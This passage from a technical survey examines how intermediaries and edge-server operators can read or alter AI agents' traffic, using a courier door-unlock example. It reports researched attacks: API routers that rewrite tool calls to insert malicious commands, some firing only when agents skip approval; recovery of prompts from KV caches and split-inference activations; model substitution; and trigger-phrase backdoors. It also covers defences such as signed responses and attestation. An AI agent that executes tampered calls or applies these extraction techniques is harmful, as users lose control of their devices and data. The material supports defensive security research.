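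Padding also does little to hide an agent's sequence of actions. The classifier in the September benchmark could still identify many team tasks without size information. Pouryousef and colleagues tried rewording the prompts, which reduced the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. They did not test padding or dummy traffic.

The most thorough defence is to send packets of equal size at fixed intervals, even when there is no data to send. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) puts the extra bandwidth at more than 100% and calls the defence impractical. It also argues that a system designed for efficiency can never reduce the leak to zero.

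For a home's door and light commands, however, a constant stream might be practical. Sending one 1,000-byte message every second uses about 86 megabytes a day in each direction, and a command would wait at most a second to be sent. Doing the same for camera video would use far more data.

### Hiding the transmission altogether

Xie and colleagues propose covert communication, which tries to hide the transmission itself so that an eavesdropper has no packets to measure. The edge server sends its reply so weakly that the signal blends into background noise, and it can use several antennas to aim the signal at the user's phone.

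The server must also hide its computation, since its emissions could reveal that it is handling a request. To do this, it runs dummy work, multiplying random matrices of the same dimensions as those in the model. It also raises the processor's speed for the private parts of a prompt, so that an observer has less time to record them. However, the change in speed might show the observer which parts are private.

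The proposal defines secrecy by how often an observer is wrong. The probability of a false alarm plus the probability of missing a real transmission must be at least 1 − ε. Blind guessing gives a sum of 1, so ε limits how much better than guessing the observer can do. The same rule applies to detecting the computation.

Xie and colleagues calculated the resulting delay for a single user in an area 50 metres square. Stricter secrecy made the service slower because it limited transmission power and processor speed. Relaxing ε from 0.2 to 0.25 did not reduce the delay further, since the server had already reached its hardware limits. They also showed that dummy work hides individual requests in a graph of processor load, but it keeps the processor constantly busy. They did not test whether an observer with an antenna could detect the transmission or the computation.

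They justify this design partly by arguing that encryption is too slow for services that must respond quickly, but they give no measurements to support this. All 28 models that McDonald and Bar Or tested streamed their replies over TLS, which suggests that encryption is fast enough.

A rough calculation also suggests that encryption adds little delay. A slow processor that encrypts only 100 megabytes per second would need 0.65 milliseconds to encrypt the 65 kilobytes that ten cloud calls sent from Zhan and colleagues' smart home. By comparison, the Raspberry Pi in the emissions experiment, running below its normal speed, took about 22.5 milliseconds for the final step in producing a single token. Opening a TLS connection also takes some time, but an agent can keep the connection open for many calls.

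The premise is more believable for tiny battery-powered sensors, or for techniques that compute on data while keeping it secret from the server, which are much slower than TLS. The courier request involves neither between the phone and the edge node.

Covert communication also protects only the radio link. The operator that receives the signal still handles the traffic, as does every later network. If the sender skipped encryption to save time, anyone who detected the signal could read the request. Covert communication might therefore help someone who needs to conceal that they are using a service, but they would still need to encrypt what they send.

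## Intermediaries that rewrite an agent's commands

A relay between the agent and the model provider can read and change the text it passes on, whereas an eavesdropper has to guess what a user said from the size and timing of encrypted packets. In 2026 researchers tested hundreds of these relays and found a few that inserted harmful commands into agents' tool calls.

### Why a relay has to read the traffic

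Developers often call a relay that serves several model providers an API router. The user gives the agent one web address and one key for the router. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, a typical router checks the caller's key, picks an account with a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, returns the reply and records how many tokens to bill.

Most of these steps require readable text. The router has to read the name of the requested model to choose a provider, and it has to replace the caller's key with the provider's. The model name and the caller's key are both inside the encrypted request, so the agent's encrypted connection has to end at the router. The router's memory then holds the prompts, the tool calls, both keys, and any passwords in the files the agent has read.

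Luo and colleagues looked at 25 popular agents and chat programs and found that 23 accept a relay, because they let users supply their own key or choose their own server address. The count doesn't measure how many people use one.

Relays can also form a chain. A developer might buy access from a reseller, who gets it from a wholesaler, who uses OpenRouter, which calls the company that runs the model. All four can read the text, though the developer chose only the reseller.

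### A tool call that changes on the way

In the courier example, a dishonest relay only has to change one value.

| Part of the response | Sent by the provider | Received by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the user | "The front door will open at three." | "The front door will open at three." |
| Tool | Schedule an unlock | Schedule an unlock |
| Door | Front | Front |
| Time | 15:00 | 14:00 |

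The agent has no reason to reject the rewritten call. The certificate is genuine because it belongs to the relay that the user chose, the tool exists, and 14:00 is a valid time. The provider did not sign the call, so the agent cannot check whether the relay changed it.

A relay can also make the text match the altered call. In the attack that Luo and colleagues built, the relay sends the changed response back to the same model and asks it to rewrite the wording around the new command, so the result has the model's usual style. In their own results, a statistical test that compares responses with the model's normal output still flagged 54.2% of the rewritten runs, although they argue that later analysis cannot tell such responses from honest ones. Such a test can raise doubts about a relay, but it can't stop a particular command.

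### The test of 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of real relays, reported in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an article based on the full paper, describes how researchers tested the routers. They opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful commands can do no damage. The agent's tasks involved running commands, installing software packages and handling files. The researchers executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as malicious only if it rewrote a tool call to use a command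 or package that an attacker controlled.

The researchers also planted bait in the traffic, including login keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the private key to a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. If someone later used one of the AWS keys, the researchers could trace it to the router it had passed through.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
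| Hid this behaviour until a trigger occurred | 0 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 (4.3%) |
| Took the planted cryptocurrency | 0 | 1 (0.3%) |

One of the two routers with a trigger did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other inserted code only when the agent ran commands without asking for approval, and only in projects written in Rust or Go. The stolen cryptocurrency was worth less than $50.

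Liu and colleagues also studied how an apparently honest router can expose its users. They leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups where router operators gather. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key.

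The researchers then set up relays with deliberately weak security on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. These decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and some became links in other people's relay chains. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval. The researchers could have changed the commands that agents ran on the computers of strangers, who had no way to see that their traffic passed through a decoy.

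### What carries over to edge gateways

These counts don't give a rate for relays in general. Even if the routers were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.1% to 18% for the paid routers (1 in 28) and 0.9% to 3.9% for the free ones (8 in 400). The data therefore can't show whether paid routers are safer or more dangerous than free ones. Finding no credential theft among the paid routers is also weak evidence that such routers don't steal credentials, since a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 5% of the time even if the true rate were 10%.

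The samples were not random either. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. The study left out enterprise and invitation-only services and may have missed routers whose triggers never occurred during testing. Deliberate tampering is probably less common among mobile operators and content-delivery networks that run edge gateways, because they have known names, contracts and reputations to lose, but nobody has measured the rate.

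The technical weakness still applies at the edge, because a gateway that ends the encrypted connection can do anything these routers did, whether its owner is dishonest or an intruder has taken control. An honest operator could also install a compromised router. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router.

Liu and colleagues built a malicious router and sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each of four common agent programs, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the programs checked whether the responses had been altered. They accepted the format of every altered command and of 99.6% of swapped software packages. These figures don't show how many commands would have run, because a permission prompt or sandbox could still have stopped them.

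The decoys point to another risk for edge services. An operator that buys model access from a cheap supplier may add relays that its customers don't know about.

### What coding agents do with altered responses

In July 2026, Fu and colleagues examined what happens after an altered response reaches an agent. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, adding bugs, stealing private data and compromising software packages. They recorded normal runs of three real programming tasks, then replayed the recordings with one malicious call inserted at a random point. The model's other responses stayed the same, so any new behaviour came from the inserted call.

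The simulated router used four methods to insert malicious calls. It replaced the whole response, added a malicious call to the genuine response, rewrote the explanation to match the new call, or had a model generate a new response that blended in the malicious call. Each combination of agent and method had 1,200 runs, one for each malicious call on each task.

None of the four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked any malicious calls, even under stricter settings. Some of those settings have a model review each command before it runs, but the review requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them too.

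The damage was also hard to see from the results. In tests with Claude Code, the task success rate fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code, when the router inserted a command to download a script and run it. The agent ran the command without triggering a review.

The study used only three tasks and ran each combination once. It also left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one. The result therefore applies to agents that work unsupervised, which include many coding agents and would include a home agent that opens the door while its owner is at work.

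### Why occasional checks miss rare tampering

A user might test a relay by sending it requests with known answers. If the relay alters a share p of its responses at random, the chance that n tests include at least one altered response is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a relay alters 1 call in 1,000, a user who runs 100 tests has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of detecting the tampering. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 tests. These figures assume that the relay tampers at random and that the user recognises every change. A test of 50 requests would find nothing on the router that waited for 50 requests before tampering.

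In November 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues published a more reassuring result in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, checked 3,332 responses to harmless coding and setup requests, and confirmed no malicious insertions.

This does not rule out tampering by the relays. The researchers planned at most 200 of these requests per relay, and if a relay tampered with 1 call in 1,000, 200 requests would have only about an 18% chance of revealing it. The requests were also separate from one another and included no credentials or executed tool calls, so they might not have met a hidden condition that triggers tampering.

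The result doesn't contradict the April study either. If 2.1% of relays inserted code, as in the combined sample of 428, a random group of 20 would contain no such relay about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also chose their relays differently, requiring most of them to have an English interface and accept credit cards or PayPal. They warn against combining the two sets of figures.

They did find that four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls, and a second round of tests 11 to 18 days later found none. The calls named a harmless placeholder tool, and the relays may have mishandled the setting. But an agent that relied on this setting to block tool calls might have run them.

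Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for the same request. Either hidden instructions added to the prompt or a different way of counting tokens would explain this.

### Rules, screening and logs

An agent can check a tool call before running it, even if it can't tell where the call came from. Liu and colleagues tested a strict rule that blocks any command that downloads from an unapproved domain or installs an unapproved package. The rule stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless commands. But it failed every time the attacker put the malicious file on an approved domain or used a script that was already on the machine.

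Fu and colleagues got much worse results from a similar list, which stopped only 31% to 44% of their malicious calls. This is probably because their test samples included harmful edits to files, which need no outside domain or package. Of the calls the list blocked, 30% to 44% were legitimate.

Strict rules should suit a home better than a programming project, because a home agent needs fewer commands. Even so, if the user had approved the period from two to four o'clock, a hub that accepts only approved hours would still accept a command whose time had been changed from three to two.

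A second model can also review calls, as long as the relay has no access to the review. When Fu and colleagues contacted the reviewing model directly, 9% to 14% of the calls that DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked were legitimate, compared with 41% to 53% for Kimi-2.7 Code. A user who can reach one provider directly might also be able to send the agent's own requests there and avoid the relay, unless cost or regional restrictions prevent it.

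Anomaly screening scores each call on suspicious features, such as risky command patterns. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it flagged 89% of plain malicious commands but only about half of those that used swapped packages or triggers. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. If a relay altered 1 call in 1,000, the user would get about 75 false alarms for every real one, even if every altered call were a plain attack. When the false alarm rate was limited to 1%, the screening caught 43.5% of plain attacks and almost none of the swapped packages.

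A tamper-evident log helps after an incident but doesn't prevent one. The version in the April study stores each request and response, the relay's address and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the response, using about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. It can show which sessions went through a dishonest relay and which passwords the relay saw, but not what the provider originally sent.

### Responses signed by the model provider

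If the provider signed each call, the agent could check where the call came from instead of judging whether it looks dangerous. Email has a similar system called DKIM, in which the sender's mail server signs a message so that the recipient can detect later changes.

The signing system that Luo and colleagues built, called sign-c, does the same for tool calls. A program at the provider takes the tool calls, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. It puts them into a standard form, so that harmless changes by a relay, such as different spacing, don't matter. It then signs the following record:

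b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s is the session, t is the turn in the conversation, q is the request and c is the tool-call part of the response. The function κ produces the standard form, and H computes its hash.

A small program beside the agent builds the same record from the request it sent and the response it received. It lets the tool call run only if the two records match and the signature is valid. If a relay changes 15:00 to 14:00, the hash changes and the program rejects the call. The session and turn numbers stop the relay from reusing yesterday's signed call to open the door today.

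The relay could remove the signature and make it look as if the provider never signs its responses. To prevent this, the program must already have the provider's public key and a record that the provider signs. It can get both directly from the provider, or the developer can build them into the software. In tests, the system added 0.0167% to the response time and rejected no genuine responses.

The relay can still refuse to forward the call, which would leave the courier outside. It could also change the text shown to the user, because the signature covers only the tool calls. An optional encryption layer in sign-c protects the rest of the message. Agents that run code from the model's ordinary text would need a signature that covers that text too. If the relay switched to a backup provider, the program would reject the response unless it already had that provider's key.

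*AEX* (2026), a proposal for tracing responses through several relays, adds that such evidence does not prove which model produced the answer. It also warns that someone who sees only the hash of a short, predictable request, such as one to open a door, could hash likely sentences until one matches. Adding a random value to each request prevents this.

No major provider appears to sign its responses in a way that an agent can check. Liu and colleagues found none that did in April 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed providers' documentation from May, found that Anthropic and Google sign some reasoning or tool-call data, but only so that their own services can check it when the agent sends it back. In November, Wu and colleagues described signed responses as unavailable through the ordinary relay services they tested.

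There is at least one smaller exception. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature on every response from its EigenAI service. The signature covers the network, model, prompt and output, so an altered output would fail the check. But the signed data includes no turn number or random value, so a relay could reuse an old response if the agent sent exactly the same prompt again.

### What a curious intermediary learns

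Signatures don't stop an intermediary from reading traffic. A relay can copy passwords and private messages without changing any response, and the user would see no sign of it. Preventing this requires a direct connection, encryption that the relay can't remove, or the kind of protected hardware that *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes.

An intermediary that never sees the user's request can still learn a lot from tool calls. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that run tools for other people's agents and carry out each call honestly, but may also analyse it. For example, a company that receives a request for normal blood pressure values and another for low-salt recipes could infer that the user has high blood pressure.

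Their method uses a language model to guess the purpose of each call from the tool's name and description, add details from the arguments, and then check the guess against the result. It combines the guesses from all the calls into one statement of what the user wanted.

The researchers tested this on ToolACE, a collection of artificial conversations, of which 1,043 involved tool calls. Three other language models judged whether the inferred purpose matched the user's actual request. The success rate ranged from 73.2% to 85.5% across the six models tested. The paper's summary gives over 85%, which only the best model reached. Real conversations could be harder to interpret, and the language models used as judges could make mistakes.

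A relay on the path to the model doesn't need this method, because it already has the user's words. The results matter more for companies that provide a single tool, such as the lock's manufacturer. If the agent sends only a door and a time, the manufacturer learns when the door will open. If the agent adds a reason, such as "courier delivery, nobody home", the manufacturer learns that too, even though the reason isn't required to open the door.

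## What the operator of an edge machine can read and change

The owner of an edge server, the host operator, controls the whole machine, including the agent's stored data, passwords and software, whereas a relay can only read and change the text that passes through it. If the server in the courier example runs both the agent and the language model, the host operator has access to everything involved in the decision to open the door.

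### What the server's memory holds

| In memory | What the operator gains by reading it | What the operator could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Knows that a courier is coming at three and that the user is probably out | Change the hour |
| System instructions | Learns which tools the agent has and what rules it follows | Remove a rule, such as asking the user before unlocking a door |
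| Calendar data | Learns where the user will be and when | Add a false delivery |
| Credentials for the calendar and lock | Can use both accounts without the agent | Stop the agent from opening the door |
| Model weights | Gets a copy of the model, which may be a trade secret | Make the model less accurate, or make it misbehave in certain cases |
| KV cache | May recover earlier text, even after the agent has deleted it | Steer the model without changing the visible prompt |

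The credentials pose the greatest danger to the user because they let the operator command the lock directly. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites evidence that even a partial leak of the system instructions helps attackers write more effective prompt injections. It also explains that public weights still need protection against changes, because removing a single critical value can ruin a model's output.

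Abdollahi and colleagues focus mainly on companies that want to keep their models and instructions secret from whoever controls the device, but a rented edge server exposes the user too.

### Recovering text from the KV cache

The KV cache is harder to read than the prompt because it consists of numbers. For each token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens.

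An operator who can read the prompt doesn't need to decode the cache. The cache matters when the prompt is gone, or when the server has moved the cache to storage that other people can reach. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) points out that services almost always store and move the cache unencrypted, because encrypting many gigabytes would slow down replies.

They recovered text from the cache in three ways. In the first layer, a token's key k comes from multiplying its numerical form x by known matrices, so someone with the weights can try to reverse the multiplication:

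x = k R⁻¹ (Wᵀ)⁻¹

Here W is the model's weight matrix for keys, and R encodes the token's position. The inversion failed for most of the newer models tested, because their W is not square and so has no unique inverse.

The second method works on any layer. The attacker runs candidate tokens through their own copy of the model, looks for the one that produces nearly the same numbers as the stored cache, then moves on to the next position. Attackers who first studied the model's caches for known text recovered prompts almost word for word from a single layer. On 1,000 real chat prompts, the overlap with the original text was at least 0.977 out of 1 for each of five models. A host operator can easily do this preparation because they can send the model any text they like.

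The attacker needs the right weights. When a customised model was attacked using only the weights of the public model it was based on, the same score ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, depending on the layer. An attack using weights from a separately trained model recovered almost nothing.

The third method adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content" to the stored cache and lets the model continue. It usually recovered the general meaning but not the exact words.

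Luo, Shao and colleagues also built a defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret matrices and puts each block in a new random order. It usually adds less than 1% to the response time. It protects a cache that leaves a secure part of the machine, but not if the host operator also controls the software that holds the secret matrices.

### What another customer can learn

Other customers on the same server can't normally read its memory, but they may be able to learn about each other's prompts through a shared cache. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse the first prompt's cache for the second, so the second reply starts sooner. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how an attacker could send a guess at someone else's prompt and measure the delay. A fast reply suggests that someone has already sent the same text.

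Luo, Shao and colleagues consider such guessing impractical because common serving software reuses the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. The attacker has to guess a whole block at once, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ possible blocks. But people don't write random tokens, so an attacker who knew the agent's standard instructions and the usual wording of a delivery request might only have to guess the hour, which leaves 24 possibilities. They would still have to match all the earlier text exactly, so an unknown name or account number near the start of the prompt would probably make the attack fail.

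A server can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each user, but separate caches use more memory and lose much of the time that sharing saves.

Software faults can expose far more. In 2023, a caching fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles and histories of other people's chats. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a similar leak by exploiting a known flaw in older versions of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. They made the server use the first customer's cache for everyone, so when two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob at the same time, both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!"

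Shi and colleagues then built a system that encrypts each user's data with a separate key and tracks who owns each part of the graphics processor's memory. The system reduced the server's capacity by about 4% to 10.7%, depending on the setup. It doesn't address information leaked through timing.

### Sending numbers instead of text

A user could try to hide the prompt from the host operator through split inference. The user's phone would run the first layers of the model and send the resulting numbers, called activations, to the server, which would run the remaining layers. Split inference also helps phones that are too weak to run the whole model.

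Fan and Wang (2026) showed in *What Does the Server See?* that the activations from a user's device do little to hide the prompt. Their attack starts with a random guess, runs it through a copy of the model's first layers and compares the result with those activations. It adjusts the guess 2,000 times to reduce the difference, then picks the nearest real token at each position.

With five layers on the user's device, the attack recovered more than 98% of the prompt's tokens for seven of ten models and at least 92% for the other three. It took about seven minutes per prompt for an eight-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, an operator who received the courier request at noon could decode it well before three.

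Running more layers on the phone may make the attack harder but doesn't reliably stop it. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. The reconstruction scored 86.88 out of 100 for matching tokens.

That attack used the model's weights, which a server operator will often have. For attacks without the weights, Dong and colleagues trained a second model to translate activations into text. It scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens, but it couldn't meaningfully reconstruct programming prompts because they differed too much from its training data.

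The server's operator may also be able to read the reply. In the arrangement that Fan and Wang tested, the server chooses each output token, so it has the reply as text. *RAC* (2026) describes a setup where the phone runs the first and last layers and the server runs only the middle ones. The server still has the activations it receives and those it sends back. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) examines how an attacker could use both to reconstruct the user's prompt and the model's response.

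The phone can add random noise to the activations before sending them. Fan and Wang measured the effect on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and had another language model rate its answers from 0 to 4. They also tested their own defence, PriPert, which sets some activations to zero, chosen to make the reconstruction as inaccurate as possible.

| Protection | Correct tokens in the reconstruction | Answer quality |
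|---|---|---|
| Weakest noise | 99.8% | 3.16 |
| Second-strongest noise | 94.5% | 2.64 |
| Strongest noise | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| PriPert, half the values set to zero | 37.3% | 2.92 |
| PriPert, 90% of the values set to zero | 3.5% | 2.34 |

Noise strong enough to hide the prompt made the answers almost useless. PriPert offered a better trade-off, but 37.3% of the reconstructed tokens were still correct, and these could include "courier" and "three". It was less effective on medical questions, where 49.4% were correct at the same setting, probably because unusual words are easier to identify. PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful graphics card, compared with about one second for plain noise, and would take longer on a phone.

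Noise does less damage if a trusted component can remove it afterwards. Multiplication by a matrix W is linear, so

W(x + n) − Wn = Wx

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a protected processor and a faster graphics processor on the same machine. The protected processor adds noise n to the activations x and sends them to the graphics processor, which multiplies them by the weights W. The protected processor then subtracts Wn from the result. An attacker reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy when no noise was added, but did little better than guessing common words when it was. The method requires the protected processor to be a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the host operator can't read.

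### A different model under the same name

The host operator can also change what the server computes. The operator can save money by running a smaller model than the customer paid for, or by rounding the model's numbers to fewer bits (quantisation). *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a busy host might also switch models to spread the load. In a home, a weaker model might misread the calendar or produce a tool call that the lock can't use.

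Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked whether unofficial resellers of access to well-known models were substituting other models. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three services. Their fingerprinting program sends each service a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the best match was a different model from the one advertised. In another three, the program identified the right model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

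Some mismatches looked like attempts to save money. At two resellers, answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But in four of the 11 cases, the best match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, which is harder to explain as cost-cutting.

The largest drop in accuracy occurred with Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though it passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers. It answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Different settings could explain this, or the test could have been wrong. In a controlled evaluation, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutes. At those rates, it would produce less than one false alarm on average among 24 honest services, so error alone is unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches.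 Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

The researchers tested only three resellers, so the results can't show how often mobile operators or content-delivery networks substitute models.

A host can also run the right model badly by mistake, which a customer might mistake for substitution. Moonshot AI, which makes the open Kimi models, investigated complaints about low test scores at other hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls the differences "widespread" and attributes a significant portion of the reported problems to incorrect settings. Tool calls can also go wrong. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls in one test without a formatting error, while a developer's first attempt to run the model on vLLM produced "broken" results.

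Smaller changes could be harder to notice. An operator could edit the agent's instructions so that it no longer asks before unlocking a door, or alter the weights so that the model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain phrase. The audits described here checked for different models and poor performance, not for hidden changes like these.

### Comparing the outputs

The simplest way to check a host is to send it questions and compare the answers with those of the promised model. Exact comparison doesn't work well because models usually choose tokens partly at random. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead measures how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it:

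z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, Hₜ is the promised model's average surprise at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. If z is above 3, the answer is unusual for that model. The method first adjusts for the host's settings, which affect all the answers, and then counts the unusual answers that remain.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The tests mixed real answers from different models. When a substitute model supplied 10% of the answers, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. It wrongly flagged honest hosts in at most 6.9% of audits.

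The method was poor at detecting substitutes similar to the promised model. In one condition, where the substitute was the previous version of that model, the audit never detected the substitute when it supplied 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied a quarter. The auditor also needs the promised model's weights, so customers can't use this method on closed models.

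For quantised models, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries needed:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of answers from the altered model, q is the chance that such an answer reveals the substitution, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. In one test on a very small model, q was 0.37. If a host uses the quantised version for 10% of answers, about 81 queries give a 95% chance of detecting the substitution. The value of q depends on the model, so larger models may need more queries.

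More thorough tests take more computing time. Kimi offers a set that takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Any of these checks can fail if the host recognises the test questions and uses the promised model only for those, a tactic that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls benchmark evasion.

### Fingerprints of the calculation

A host can also send evidence of its computation with each answer. TOPLOC, a method Prime Intellect published in 2025, records the largest activations in the model's last layer and encodes them in about 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and compares the activations, allowing for small differences in how processors round numbers. Checking is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the existing tokens at once.

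The checker still needs the model's weights and the user's private prompt. A dishonest host could also write the answer with a cheaper model, then run it once through the promised model to produce a valid fingerprint. This would reduce the host's savings, but the user would still get the cheaper model's answer.

### Re-running a sample of answers

A customer who has the weights can also re-run some of the host's real answers on a trusted machine. Suppose they check a random 1% and the host has substituted 300 answers. Each substituted answer has a 99% chance of avoiding the check, so the chance of catching at least one is

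1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This adds only about 1% to the computing work, but the estimate assumes that the comparison always detects a substitute. If it detects only half of them, the chance of detection falls to about 78%.

Sampling is much less likely to catch rare changes. If the operator substitutes 30 answers, the chance of catching at least one is about 26%. If the operator alters only the answer about the courier, the chance is 1%.

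The customer should choose which answers to check after receiving them, so that the host can't behave well only when someone is checking. The customer also needs a record of the exact prompt and settings. If the comparison wrongly rejects 1% of honest answers, checking 100 honest answers will produce one false alarm on average.

### Mathematical proof

Some methods check the mathematics itself. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and Freivalds' algorithm can check a product without repeating the multiplication. To test whether A × B = C, the checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. If r contains only zeros and ones, a wrong product passes one test at most half the time and ten independent tests at most 1 time in 1,024. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, one test needs about 1,365 times fewer multiplications than the full calculation.

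Batan Arachchige and colleagues describe an earlier system, Slalom, that uses this algorithm to check work done by an untrusted graphics processor. Slalom converts the model's numbers into a form that allows exact arithmetic, but the conversion reduces accuracy. A trusted component must also perform the steps that aren't matrix multiplications.

A cryptographic proof can cover the whole calculation. The host publishes a short code that commits it to a particular set of weights, then proves that those weights produced the answer, without revealing them. This would work for closed models and wouldn't depend on sampling, but creating the proof takes a lot of computing. In 2024, zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a 13-billion-parameter model, though newer systems may be faster. The customer would also need to know that the published code belongs to the promised model.

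### Why these checks may not protect the door

If a host substitutes an answer that causes an agent to open a door at two o'clock, and a check detects the substitution at five, the user can change hosts or ask for a refund, but the door has already been opened. Checks after the event work best when the damage is reversible and the host has a reputation or future payments to lose.

For the courier request, the model schedules the door to unlock hours later, so the hub could wait for a second machine to re-run the request before accepting the command. Waiting would be less practical for a command to open the door immediately, because re-running the model would probably take seconds.

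Even a perfect check of the model would miss a change to its input, such as a false calendar entry. To detect this, the checker would need the original request from the phone and the original entry from the calendar service.

It also would not stop an operator who had copied the lock's credential from opening the door without the model. Keeping the credential on the home hub would prevent this, as long as the hub also enforces the user's approved hours.

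## Protected hardware and remote attestation

By the time a customer checks a host's answers, the host has already read the data, and in the courier example the door may already have opened. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory the machine's operating system can't read or alter. It is meant to keep the host's operator from accessing the data at all. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEEs separate who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. In that example, the edge server's owner runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel or AMD secures it, and the user controls the data. The user then has to trust the manufacturer instead of the owner.

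### How the processor keeps the operator out

On an ordinary server, the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides one machine into several virtual machines, can read all the memory. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor reserves some memory for a confidential virtual machine and blocks the operating system and hypervisor from reading or changing it.

Most server designs also encrypt this memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how an encryption engine inside the processor uses a separate temporary key for each confidential virtual machine. The data is readable inside the processor, but the memory modules hold only ciphertext. Intel's version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). An older Intel design, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual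 machine.

The host operator still controls the rest of the machine, including how much processor time and memory the confidential virtual machine gets. The operator can also switch it off, so a trusted execution environment (TEE) can't guarantee that an agent will be running when it's needed, for example to open a door for a courier.

### How attestation works

Protected memory is no help if the operator loads the wrong software into it, such as a version of the agent that sends a copy of every calendar entry to the operator. Remote attestation lets the phone find out which software is running before it sends anything:

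1. The processor loads the agent's software into the TEE and computes its hash, called the measurement (m). Any change to the software would produce a different measurement.
2. The software creates a pair of keys for its connections. The private key stays inside the TEE, and the public key (pk) goes to the phone.
3. The phone sends a random number (n) that it has never used before.
4. The hardware signs a report, using a key that only a genuine TEE should hold:

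   report = Sign(m, n, H(pk))

H(pk) is the hash of the public key.
5. The phone checks that the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer, that m belongs to the software it expects, that n is the number it just sent, and that H(pk) matches the key used for its connection.
6. The phone sends the request and the login token only if every check succeeds.

The random number stops the operator from reusing a report made before they changed the software. The public key's hash ties the report to the connection. Without the hash, the operator could run the correct software in a TEE, pass its genuine report to the phone, and terminate the phone's encrypted connection in an ordinary program outside the TEE. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes connections that include only the random number as weak for this reason.

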